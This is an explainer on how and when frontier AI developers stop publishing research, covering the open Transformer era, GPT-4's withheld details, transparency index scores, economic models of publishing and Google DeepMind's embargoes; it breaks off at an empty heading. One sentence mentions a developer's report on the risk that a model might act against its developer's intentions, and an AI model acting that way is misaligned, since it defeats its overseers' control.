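# Forecasting when AI developers stop publishing research and keep it secret

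## What it means for an AI developer to go from publishing to secrecy

An AI developer is a company or laboratory that builds artificial intelligence systems. During the 2010s the largest AI developers published much of their research in papers that anyone could read, often with the computer code. Many of them now delay papers, leave out the details others would need to repeat the work, or publish nothing at all on some subjects. The change matters most at frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train models at or near the highest capability of the time. Rival companies and academics used to build on what these companies published. Governments and outside safety researchers still rely on their disclosures to judge what the newest models can do.

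### Why AI research was open in the 2010s

Technology companies usually keep their research to themselves, and AI was an exception partly because of hiring. The ideas behind current models developed over decades in universities. When companies began to recruit the academics who knew the subject, they offered higher pay and promised that the recruits could keep publishing, according to Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*. Researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton at Google and Yann LeCun at Meta then shared what they learned with the universities by publishing papers. The companies also had less to lose by publishing at the time. Some observers, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), point out that secrecy arrived at about the time the models became economically useful.

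The best-known product of the open period is the Transformer, the design used in nearly all large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), written by eight researchers working at Google, described a network in which every word of a sentence can draw directly on every other word. Earlier designs mostly passed information along one word at a time. The paper gave the equations, the number and size of the layers, the training data (a standard collection of about 4.5 million English and German sentence pairs) and the hardware (one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips). It also gave the training time (12 hours for the smaller model, three and a half days for the larger), the formula for adjusting the learning rate, and a link to the code. A reader with a similar machine could in principle have repeated the main experiment within a week.

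OpenAI built its GPT models on this design. Six years after the Google paper, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited it and described GPT-4 as a Transformer-style model, but gave no further details about architecture, model size, hardware, training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), dataset construction or training method. The Google paper had included nearly all of these details about its own models.

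### What a developer can make public

A research paper such as the Google one combines several things that a developer can also publish, or keep back, separately:

- ideas and methods: how the developer designed and trained the model
- experimental results: how the model scored on tests, and any discoveries that people made with it
- code: the programs that carry out the training or the testing
- training data: the text, images or other material from which the model learned
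- model weights: the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so that whoever has them can run it
- safety findings: tests for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, which developers usually report in a system card, a public document on a model's abilities, tests and risks
- the existence of a model, or of a finding

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted these parts by whether they give outsiders access to the model, help them analyse its risks, or help them build a copy. Developers may withhold material for risk analysis, such as training data, because of intellectual property, consent or privacy. For the training code or a full technical paper, Solaiman also lists competition and fear of misuse.

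A company can disclose some things about a model and keep others secret. For GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the methods and the data but published exam scores (including a result around the top 10 per cent on a simulated bar exam), a long system card and the code of its testing framework. Even most models that people call open come with only the final weights, without the data or the source code, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* notes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on how much they disclose, placed Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta in its bottom half, although all three were prominent for releasing weights. Some companies that released no weights scored highly.

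Safety findings can also be public when the model is not. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available, but still published a detailed system card for it. Its separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered the risk that the model might act against its developer's intentions. Two years earlier the company had told Albergotti that it would publish all of its safety research but withhold findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Such a company is hard to call either open or closed. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) similarly argues that the benefits and risks of a model release depend on which combination of components the developer makes public.

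### Forms of withholding

Withholding covers anything from briefly delaying publication to never publishing. A developer may embargo a finished paper for a fixed period, as Google DeepMind has done with some of its papers. It may also release something in stages. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and used the time to study the risks with outside partners.

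Removing details from a paper is a bigger step toward secrecy than delaying it, because the details may never be published. The GPT-4 report, for example, describes what the model could do but gives very little information about how to make one.

A developer can also share full details only with selected outsiders. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 report that it planned to give more technical details to third parties who could advise it on how much to disclose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement for models that companies use in their own research. Regulators and trusted auditors would see the sensitive facts, under a nondisclosure agreement if necessary, and the public would get a summary.

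Solaiman's scale begins with the most extreme case, a system that only a select group within the company knows exists, even after training has finished. Outsiders can't count such systems, so any public record of withholding is likely to be incomplete.

A single piece of research can pass through several of these forms. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told US agencies they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. Those conversations began around the summer and stayed secret for months. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they would not publish their methods or the exact timelines of discovery.

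Developers don't always control when their work becomes public. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Outsiders also can't tell whether a developer is delaying a paper or withholding it permanently unless the paper appears.

### Secrecy about research and the decision to release a model

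Whether a company sells a model does not show whether it is secretive about its research. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 while hiding its methods. Claude Mythos Preview was not on general sale, but the public could read at length about its tests. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years, and the proof is public.

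A developer can also release a model with different levels of access for different people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but only vetted people and organisations can access Mythos directly.

Forecasts about public access to AI models leave open whether companies will keep publishing papers about them. According to Mills, people inside and outside Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal deployment, which means using a model only inside the company that built it. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear answer on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies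 to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. Some participants thought the answer would vary by company. A company could also sell a weaker version and keep the full one.

The two decisions affect each other. If nobody outside can use a model, only the developer can study it, and Solaiman warns that the examples a developer chooses to show may give a poor idea of what the system can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know particularly little about systems deployed internally. A company's papers and system cards are most of the evidence about such systems, so outsiders lose more when the company stops publishing them than they would if the model were on sale.

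Charnock and colleagues use a broader definition of internal deployment, which covers any model that does important work inside a developer, such as writing training code, even if customers can use it too. That suits their purpose of tracking the risks of such work. The narrower definition, which excludes models that customers can use, is more useful for questions about secrecy because those models are not hidden.

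### Terms for the reasons behind withholding

An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information. For example, a correct description of how to break a widely used code helps thieves as much as engineers. AI researchers were discussing this problem well before the current models. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya (2019) examined how published work on generating artificial video, sound and text could lead to harm, and which precautions the field might borrow from other sciences.

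A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors don't have it, and that its owner takes steps to keep from them. The law protects it only while it stays secret. In AI, a training method or a recipe for preparing data can be a trade secret. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets (summarised in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

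Spillover is the benefit that rivals get from research they did not pay for. Google paid for the work on the Transformer, and OpenAI and many others built products on it.

The same fact can be a trade secret and an information hazard. An efficient training method would help a competitor and might also help someone with bad intentions. OpenAI gave both reasons in one sentence of the GPT-4 report, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications", and did not say how much each counted. This makes it hard to tell from a company's own statements why it stopped publishing.

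### What counts as a switch, and what a forecast needs

A switch is a lasting change in which a developer stops publishing a kind of research it used to publish. OpenAI's initial withholding of GPT-2 was not a switch, since it released the full model after nine months. The GPT-4 report is a stronger candidate. OpenAI had disclosed parameter counts (the number of learned values in a model) when it released GPT-2, but it left GPT-4's size out of the report. Almost a year later, Albergotti found that the company was still releasing very little about its most advanced work. Even so, the change affected only methods, because OpenAI published safety findings in the same report.

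The cryptography findings are harder to classify because the answer depends on how broadly a kind of research is defined. Shortly before the joint statement, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, a family of techniques meant to resist quantum computers. If all cryptography counts as one kind of research, the company was publishing it and withholding it in the same weeks. If research on weaknesses in the systems that now protect the internet counts separately, Anthropic may never have published any, in which case it did not switch from publishing to secrecy.

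A forecast needs to specify a developer, a kind of research, an event that outsiders can observe, and a date. Without the developer and the kind of research, almost any company will seem to be growing more secretive in some ways and more open in others. The date is necessary because the event is often a lack of publications, which can only be established over a set period.

Take the question "will this lab go dark?", asked about Anthropic at the end of 2026. As it stands, nobody could say what would settle it. It can be replaced with three questions that public evidence could answer:

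1. Will Anthropic put a new model on general sale before 1 January 2028 and fail to publish a system card for it within 30 days? The launch announcement and the company's website would settle this. A yes would be a clear break, given that Anthropic published a card even for a model it did not put on general sale.
2. Will Anthropic publish, before 1 January 2028, a technical account of any of the weaknesses that it and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026? A paper that identifies the affected system and explains the weakness would count. A no would mean that the withholding had lasted for more than a year.
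3. Will the whole of 2027 pass without Anthropic publishing a new mathematical proof found by one of its models? The company's public releases would settle it, and a yes would suggest a switch in a kind of research that it published in 2026.

The answers could easily differ. Anthropic might continue with system cards and proofs and never explain the weaknesses, which would be a narrow and perhaps defensible kind of secrecy. Some details of wording also need a decision in advance, for example whether a two-page summary counts as a system card, or whether the second question resolves as yes if an outside researcher rediscovers a weakness and publishes it first. (As worded, it does not.)

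Other questions may be more important but have no public answer. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and Charnock and colleagues class these summaries as non-public reports to regulators. Outsiders could not score a forecast that depends on what the summaries contain. They also could not score a forecast that a company is hiding a model much stronger than any it has acknowledged, unless the company later disclosed the model or somebody leaked it.

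## How much AI developers still publish

Several research groups have measured how openly AI developers publish, and their results seem to conflict. Authors at the main AI conferences share code and data far more often than they did ten years ago. But most large AI companies disclose little about how they build their main models, and some disclose less than they used to. The studies measure different things, and each leaves out a large part of what companies publish.

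### Papers from AI start-ups

In July 2026 John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies the reliability of science, and his colleagues posted a preprint on how much AI start-ups contribute to the scientific literature. They searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints led by staff at all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies valued at more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. According to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"; 许, 2026), they found 2,077 publications, of which 1,389 had passed peer review and 688 were preprints. More than half of the companies had none.

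The top 5 per cent of companies, about 16 of them, drew more than 90 per cent of the citations, and OpenAI alone drew nearly 40 per cent. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, but only eight people there had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria. Together, the start-ups produced about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025.

Ioannidis had studied biotechnology unicorns before. In 2015 he was the first to publicly question the lack of peer-reviewed research at Theranos, a blood-testing company that turned out to have faked its data. The purpose of his AI study is similar: to see whether outsiders can check what a company says about its technology. The study is less useful for judging whether a company has become more secretive. Its totals cover 28 years, so they don't show whether any company publishes less than it used to, and a start-up that has never published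 a paper can't have stopped. Citations also build up over time, so much of OpenAI's large share probably comes from papers it published in its more open years.

The study also leaves out blog posts and technical reports. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models, said that many AI companies now announce models and release code or data this way because peer review can take months or years. This is a serious gap for frontier developers, because much of what they disclose is in system cards and reports such as the one on GPT-4. The study omits Google and Meta, two of the main publishers of the 2010s, because they are listed companies and not start-ups.

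### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton run an index that covers disclosures in any form, including blog posts and technical reports. It scores companies that build foundation models, which are large models that can serve as the basis for many products. A company earns one point for each of 100 indicators it meets. Each indicator is a question with a written standard for what counts as a yes, such as whether the company discloses how much computing it used in the final training run. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources that go into a model (data, computing, code), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

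Two members of the team score every indicator separately. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, they agreed in 89.4 per cent of 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their scores and could correct them or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Indicators | Source of the information |
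|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | original 100 | the team's search of public material |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | same 100 | reports that the companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | revised, with 9 unchanged | 7 company reports, 6 searches by the team |

The December 2025 edition was still the latest one a year later. Seven of the nine companies that also appeared in the 2024 edition scored lower in 2025. Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5, Amazon by 2, and AI21 Labs by fewer than 10. The other two, IBM and Writer, sell mainly to other businesses. Both improved, and IBM's 95 was the highest score in any edition. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI were the top two in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025.

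In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies disclosed least about how they build their models. They earned on average 9.2 of the 34 points for data, computing and other resources. Mistral and the image-generation company Midjourney earned none of these points, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Google had published this kind of detail about the Transformer in 2017. Companies were more willing to report tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but they often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

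The averages are a poor guide to how much companies changed from year to year, because the method changed each time. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept the 2023 indicators, but the team now asked companies to write their own reports. In these reports, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which explains much of the rise from 37 to 58. In 2025 the team replaced or altered 91 of the indicators and made several of them stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in very general terms, such as "text generation", but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically worked to improve in the later stages of training.

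The Index also covered a different group of companies in 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney entered with scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point fall.

Companies were also less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the team contacted submitted reports, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. One company that declined said its staff were too busy, and another said this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses. Mistral and Anthropic submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the team searched for their information itself. Part of Mistral's large fall may therefore come from the missing report rather than from removing public information, although declining to answer questions it answered a year earlier is also a form of withholding.

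Comparing a single company's disclosures on the same item from year to year avoids most of these problems. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing used to train its model (about 6 × 10²³ operations), the energy used and the carbon emitted. In 2025 it disclosed none of the three, even though its overall score was one of the highest. This is much closer to a switch from publishing to secrecy than a fall in the average score is, although AI21 Labs is not a frontier developer and may disclose these figures again.

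### Training data for downloadable models

Even developers that release their model weights often withhold the training data. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, measured how common this is using Hugging Face download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000. They also used a filter that counted only downloads of models less than a year old, because automatic software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses. Paid annotators recorded further details, such as the sources of the training data, for 2,875 of the most popular models, which made up about half of all downloads.

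The share of downloads that went to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. In 2025, for the first time, people downloaded models with open weights but undisclosed data more often than fully open ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a smaller and more recent check, suggests that this has not reversed. None of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the information about training data asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

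The fall in the share of downloads going to models with disclosed data does not show that any particular developer became more secretive. The share also falls when people switch from a model whose developer disclosed the data to one whose developer never did. Before late 2022, most downloads were of small models for classifying text and images, such as Google's BERT. Users later moved to image generators and then to large language models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The study also does not cover models that companies offer only through their own servers, which include most of the strongest ones.

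### Papers at AI conferences

The best evidence of growing openness comes from conference papers. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to analyse 56,800 papers, covering everything published at five leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. They checked each paper for seven things that help others repeat an experiment:

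- open code
- open data
- how the authors divided the data between training and testing
- an outline of the algorithm
- the hardware
- the software
- the settings of the experiment

About 52,000 of the papers reported experiments. The share of these with both open code and open data rose from 11 per cent in 2014 to 64 per cent in 2024, while the share with neither fell from 29 to 4 per cent. The share that documented at least five of the seven items rose from 8 to 43 per cent. Checklists for authors can't have started the trend, because sharing was already rising before 2019, when NeurIPS became the first of the five conferences to introduce one. Coakley and colleagues see the trend as part of a wider movement towards open science.

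They also estimated that independent researchers could reproduce 64 per cent of the 2024 papers, up from 28 per cent in 2014. They based these figures on success rates from an earlier study and did not rerun any experiments themselves. In that study, researchers reproduced six of seven papers that came with code and data, and five of fifteen that came with data only. Those 22 papers are a small sample for an estimate about tens of thousands, so the rise in reproducibility is much less well established than the rise in sharing.

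The sample contains only papers that researchers chose to submit and conferences accepted. If a company stops writing papers on a subject, the missing papers aren't in the data, so they can't lower the sharing rate. The field also grew from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, so the averages might hardly change even if two or three companies stopped publishing entirely.

Some large developers have not withdrawn from publishing. Google DeepMind still publishes so many papers that anyone judging by quantity would probably call it an open laboratory.

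### How a lab can publish more and reveal less

These findings are compatible because a company's most valuable research may make up only a small share of its papers. For example, a hypothetical lab might publish 100 papers in one year and 150 three years later. The "with code and data" columns show how many of the papers come with both.

| Subject | Papers, year 1 | With code and data | Papers, year 4 | With code and data |
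|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the lab trains its largest models | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses in medicine and science | 30 | 18 | 70 | 42 |
| Tests of models | 20 | 12 | 40 | 24 |
| Theory and small experiments | 30 | 18 | 40 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 150 | 90 |

The lab now publishes 50 per cent more papers, and the proportion with code and data has risen from 50 to 60 per cent. That proportion rose only because the lab stopped publishing papers on its largest models, for which it rarely shared code or data. For its other papers, the proportion was 60 per cent in both years. Rivals used to learn how the lab trained its best models from 20 papers a year, and the lab no longer publishes any of these.

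Counting publications can miss a shift to secrecy. If Google had kept the Transformer to itself in 2017, its count for that year would have been lower by only one. A lab can also keep publishing about training but leave out its newest methods or describe only experiments on small models. The GPT-4 report would count as a publication even though it leaves out the methods. Somebody who knows the subject therefore has to read the papers and judge whether a competitor could use them.

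Google DeepMind publishes many papers, but Google earned no points for information about the model itself when the Index team scored Gemini 2.5. A company can therefore publish a great deal and still say little about its main product, though the score doesn't prove that Google is hiding any particular discovery.

Scores on the Index can mislead in a similar way, because every indicator is worth one point. A company gets as much credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for describing the model's architecture in detail, which would be far more useful to a rival. Ghosh argues that the important thing is whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check the results and build on them, and that it matters little whether it publishes in a journal or on a blog. That is a good general test of openness, but a company could pass it for a minor model and fail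 it for its best one.

### Measures for dating a switch

The average Index score, the share of Hugging Face downloads and the rate of code sharing at conferences combine data from many developers, so they can show a trend in the field but not when one company stopped publishing something.

For information about models, the most practical method is to keep a fixed list of items, such as the model's size, its architecture, the amount of computing used in training and the main sources of data, and check it each time the developer releases a new main model. If the developer disclosed an item for one model but not the next, the change happened between the two releases. OpenAI gave the size of GPT-3 in 2020 and withheld that of GPT-4 in March 2023, so the change could have happened at any point in almost three years. Developers now release models much more often, so this period would usually be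 only months. One omission could be an oversight, so the forecaster should wait for at least one more release before calling it a switch. The Index team's published reports on each company can supply some of the data, if the forecaster compares only items whose definitions stayed the same.

Research papers don't appear on a regular schedule, so a gap may be due to chance. If a lab publishes papers on training methods at random times, averaging one every two months, the chance of seeing none for six months is about 5 per cent (e⁻³, because three would be expected), even if nothing has changed. For a lab that averages only two such papers a year, an 18-month gap is equally unlikely. Papers also cluster around conference deadlines and model launches, so it is sensible to wait somewhat longer before concluding that a lab has stopped publishing. The forecaster also has to add the length of any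 new embargo to the wait, because a lab that starts holding every paper back for six months will leave a six-month gap even if it still publishes everything.

Reports from inside a company can reveal a change earlier than a count of published papers can. In February 2024 Albergotti reported that the top AI firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. Papers already finished could still have been appearing at the time, so a count would have shown the change only later. But such reports seldom say exactly which research a new rule covers or when it took effect. A public announcement is more precise but may come late. For example, the joint statement on cryptography by Anthropic and OpenAI followed months of secrecy.

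Without an announcement or a reliable report, a forecaster has to infer from the papers when a developer began keeping its research on a subject secret. The best estimate is shortly after the last paper on that subject, although nobody could have recognised the change until the gap in publication was too long to be due to chance.

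## How commercial competition ends publication

Publishing research helps a company's competitors, so the company needs something in return. For most of the 2010s AI companies got enough in return, and publishing did them little harm because few sold the kind of model they wrote about. In November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and its success showed that companies could make a lot of money selling language models. Competitors then had more to gain from each other's papers, and several companies began to hold back the research behind their main products.

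### What a company gains from publishing

The clearest gain from publishing is in hiring. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) explained why companies were publishing so much when most leading AI developers were still fairly open. Researchers prefer employers that let them publish, partly because papers build their reputation with peers and possible future employers. Bostrom thought this motive was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. A company that wants to hire them therefore has a selfish reason to let them publish.

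Research can also impress customers. Nicolas Chapados, who heads the 55-person AI research group at the software company ServiceNow, says in *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024) that the group helps prove to potential customers and hires that the company is serious about AI, and helps it pick out the developments worth pursuing. Economists call this second benefit absorptive capacity, meaning that people who do original research are better at understanding and using other people's. It is a reason to do research, but a company can have it without publishing.

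Outsiders may also improve what a company gives away. In February 2024 the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere released Aya, a language model that works in 101 languages, along with its training data. Thousands of independent researchers had helped develop Aya. Cohere used what it learned from the project in the models it sells, and its vice-president Sara Hooker told Hemmadi that one of them performs particularly well in Arabic, Korean and Simplified Chinese. Cohere still withholds some of its own training data and some techniques that improve performance.

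A company can also profit from a free idea if it owns something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore and earns something from its own deposits even if every other company copies the technique. In AI, the thing owned is often computing power. According to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), Google benefited from openness because it led customers to use Google's specialised AI servers.

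### What publishing costs

The best evidence on what companies lose by publishing comes from manufacturing. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) uses patents to trace who benefited from 800,000 papers that companies published between 1980 and 2015. If a company's patent cites one of its own papers, the company probably used the research, and if a competitor's patent cites the paper, the competitor probably used it.

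Their model has two competing companies, only one of which does research. The research makes it cheaper for that company to develop new products, but some of the knowledge reaches the competitor and lowers its costs too. The company therefore adds research until, for the last unit of it:

saving on its own product development = cost of the research + profit lost to the competitor's extra innovation

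More spillover makes the last term larger, so the company does less research. This prediction is sure to hold only if the two companies don't adjust their plans for new products in response to each other. If they do, more spillover could either increase or reduce research, and we need data to determine which.

In a draft of the same paper, Arora and colleagues (2020) studied 3,807 American companies, which published 16 papers a year on average. Each extra citation from a competitor's patent was associated with about 0.2 fewer papers a year, and each extra citation from the company's own patents with about 0.3 more. The stock market also valued a company's research less when competitors used it. Arora and colleagues do not claim that these relationships are causal. However, the link between competitors' citations and fewer papers became stronger when they isolated the part of competitors'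 patenting that was due to tax credits, which have little to do with the quality of a company's own science.

The study counts papers, and Arora and colleagues assume that companies normally publish their research. A fall in papers could therefore mean less research or more secrecy. In AI, the cause seems to be mainly secrecy. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by roughly 97 per cent a year since 2022 and Anthropic's by 152 per cent, so neither company is cutting back on research.

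The draft also found that companies were worth more when their competitors published more, and less when their competitors patented more. Each company therefore gains when the others publish, whether or not it publishes its own results. It has no commercial reason to consider what its competitors will lose if it withholds a paper.

Patents let drug companies publish a discovery and still control it. Patents have given AI companies much less protection, two researchers told 许. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas said that AI companies often gain very little from disclosing technical advances. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta called the Transformer paper a classic warning, because Google patented parts of the technology but nobody paid Google for it.

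### A rule for when to publish

These gains and costs can be combined in a simple rule. A company publishes a result as long as

R + C > s × d × v

where

- R is what the paper adds to recruitment and reputation
- C is the value of the improvements that other people make
- s is the chance that competitors use the result
- d is the number of months of lead the company loses if they do
- v is the profit from one month of lead

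Suppose R and C together are worth $3 million for a paper, competitors have a 50 per cent chance of using it, and the company would lose six months of lead if they did. If a month of lead is worth $0.2 million, the expected cost of publishing is 0.5 × 6 × $0.2 million = $0.6 million, so the company publishes. If a month of lead is worth $20 million, the expected cost is $60 million, so the company withholds the paper. The company switches to withholding at $1 million a month, where the expected cost reaches $3 million. A change in the market can therefore affect the decision even if the paper and the researchers stay the same.

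The value of a lead includes future profits, which are hard to predict. In 2017 a few months' lead in language models was worth little to Google, so publishing the Transformer seemed to give up little. The design became extremely valuable about five years later, but by then anybody could use it. A company that has learned from this may stop publishing on a subject before it has a product to protect.

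The rule applies to each result separately, so a company can be open about some subjects and secretive about others. Chapados told Hemmadi that ServiceNow, for example, is less likely to publish about technology it is currently building into products. When it does publish, it replaces its own data with public data, which makes the paper less useful to a competitor. The rule doesn't account for the time it takes to write papers, which matters more to small companies. Richard Socher, who runs the start-up You.com, said publishing only makes sense once a start-up is profitable.

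Anyone who chooses the numbers after a decision can make the rule fit almost any outcome. The rule is useful only if other evidence, such as a company's sales or its lead over competitors, can show what the numbers were, or at least whether they rose or fell.

### Why a company might delay a paper

A company that waits to publish can keep its lead and still get much of the benefit of publishing, including papers with its researchers' names on them. Competitors often find the same result on their own. If they would do so in six months, the company gives up six months of lead by publishing today, three by publishing in three months, and none by publishing in six.

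The table uses the same numbers as before, with a month of lead worth $20 million. It also assumes that the benefit of publishing falls by 5 per cent of its original value with each month of delay, because the result becomes less new and somebody else may publish it first.

| When the company publishes | Benefit (R + C) | Expected cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | $3.0 million | $60 million | −$57.0 million |
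| After 3 months | $2.55 million | $30 million | −$27.45 million |
| After 6 months | $2.1 million | $0 | $2.1 million |
| After 12 months | $1.2 million | $0 | $1.2 million |
| Never | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The best embargo lasts as long as competitors would need to find the result themselves. The company can only guess how long that is. Guessing too low is much more expensive (in this example, $10 million per month) than guessing too high ($0.15 million per month), so companies should choose embargoes longer than their best guess.

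An embargo doesn't help with a result that competitors are far from finding. If they would need two years to find it, publishing after six months still gives up 18 months of lead, at an expected cost of $180 million. Waiting two years would leave no benefit from publishing, since that benefit falls by 5 per cent of its original value each month and is gone after 20 months. The company would do best never to publish. Under an embargo policy, a company can therefore publish its ordinary results while keeping its most original ones secret.

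### OpenAI and GPT-4

In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the methods. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*, that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to copy its achievement quickly. He said safety would become an important reason later, when more capable models could easily do serious harm.

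Sutskever took a similar position a month later in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He argued that sharing very powerful future models would be irresponsible, but that current models were not that capable. OpenAI was already closed by then. His statements are fairly strong evidence that competition was the main cause, because safety would have been the more flattering explanation and he did believe that openness would become dangerous. According to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, he told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so widely.

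The timing also fits, though not perfectly. OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT customers about four months after ChatGPT appeared, when a lead over competitors had suddenly become valuable. Ryan Lowe, who co-led the company's alignment team, told Kahn that feedback from ChatGPT's users had helped refine GPT-4. A company that is ahead gets more users, and their feedback can help it stay ahead, so each month of lead is worth more. But ChatGPT can't explain all of OpenAI's secrecy, because the company had already withheld GPT-3's weights in 2020, before it had a product on this scale.

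OpenAI was also selective about what it put in the report, so it got some of the reputation that comes from publishing while giving competitors little they could use. It described how it had predicted GPT-4's final loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. This showed customers and possible recruits that the company could plan very large training runs reliably. The report gave the general form of the equation it used for the prediction, but expressed all amounts of computing as fractions of GPT-4's own and did not explain the methods that made training so predictable.

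### Google after ChatGPT

Google began restricting publication at about the same time. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Dean had previously encouraged his researchers to publish as much as academics do, and they had produced nearly 500 studies since 2019. Under the new policy, Google would release a paper only after it had a chance to use the findings in its own products, according to Fox Business's summary of the same report. One reason for the policy was concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT.

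This embargo ended with an event rather than on a set date. Such an embargo protects a lead well, because the lead matters most while the company is turning research into a product. It also means outsiders cannot predict how long the delay will last.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, into which Google had by then merged its main AI research, had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the changes were meant to protect the company's position in AI (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). One current researcher, quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, could not imagine the company "putting out the Transformer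 paper for general use now".

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. This reply is compatible with an embargo, because a delayed paper still contributes. It doesn't settle whether the review also stopped some papers permanently, which would be closer to a switch.

Some of the papers that DeepMind reportedly held back would not have helped competitors build better models. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, these included work that showed Google's models performing worse than others and work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's models. The rule can account for the first kind if R can be negative, since a paper that embarrasses a company can damage its reputation. The second kind is harder to explain this way.

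Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind now releasing something as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting the structure of proteins, so readily. Under the rule, DeepMind should be relatively unlikely to withhold such research, because it reveals little about Google's main AI product. But a company can also publish less science by reassigning its scientists. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that over the previous year DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the second AlphaFold paper, some to Google's Gemini models and others to different scientific projects.

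### What secrecy cost Google in recruits

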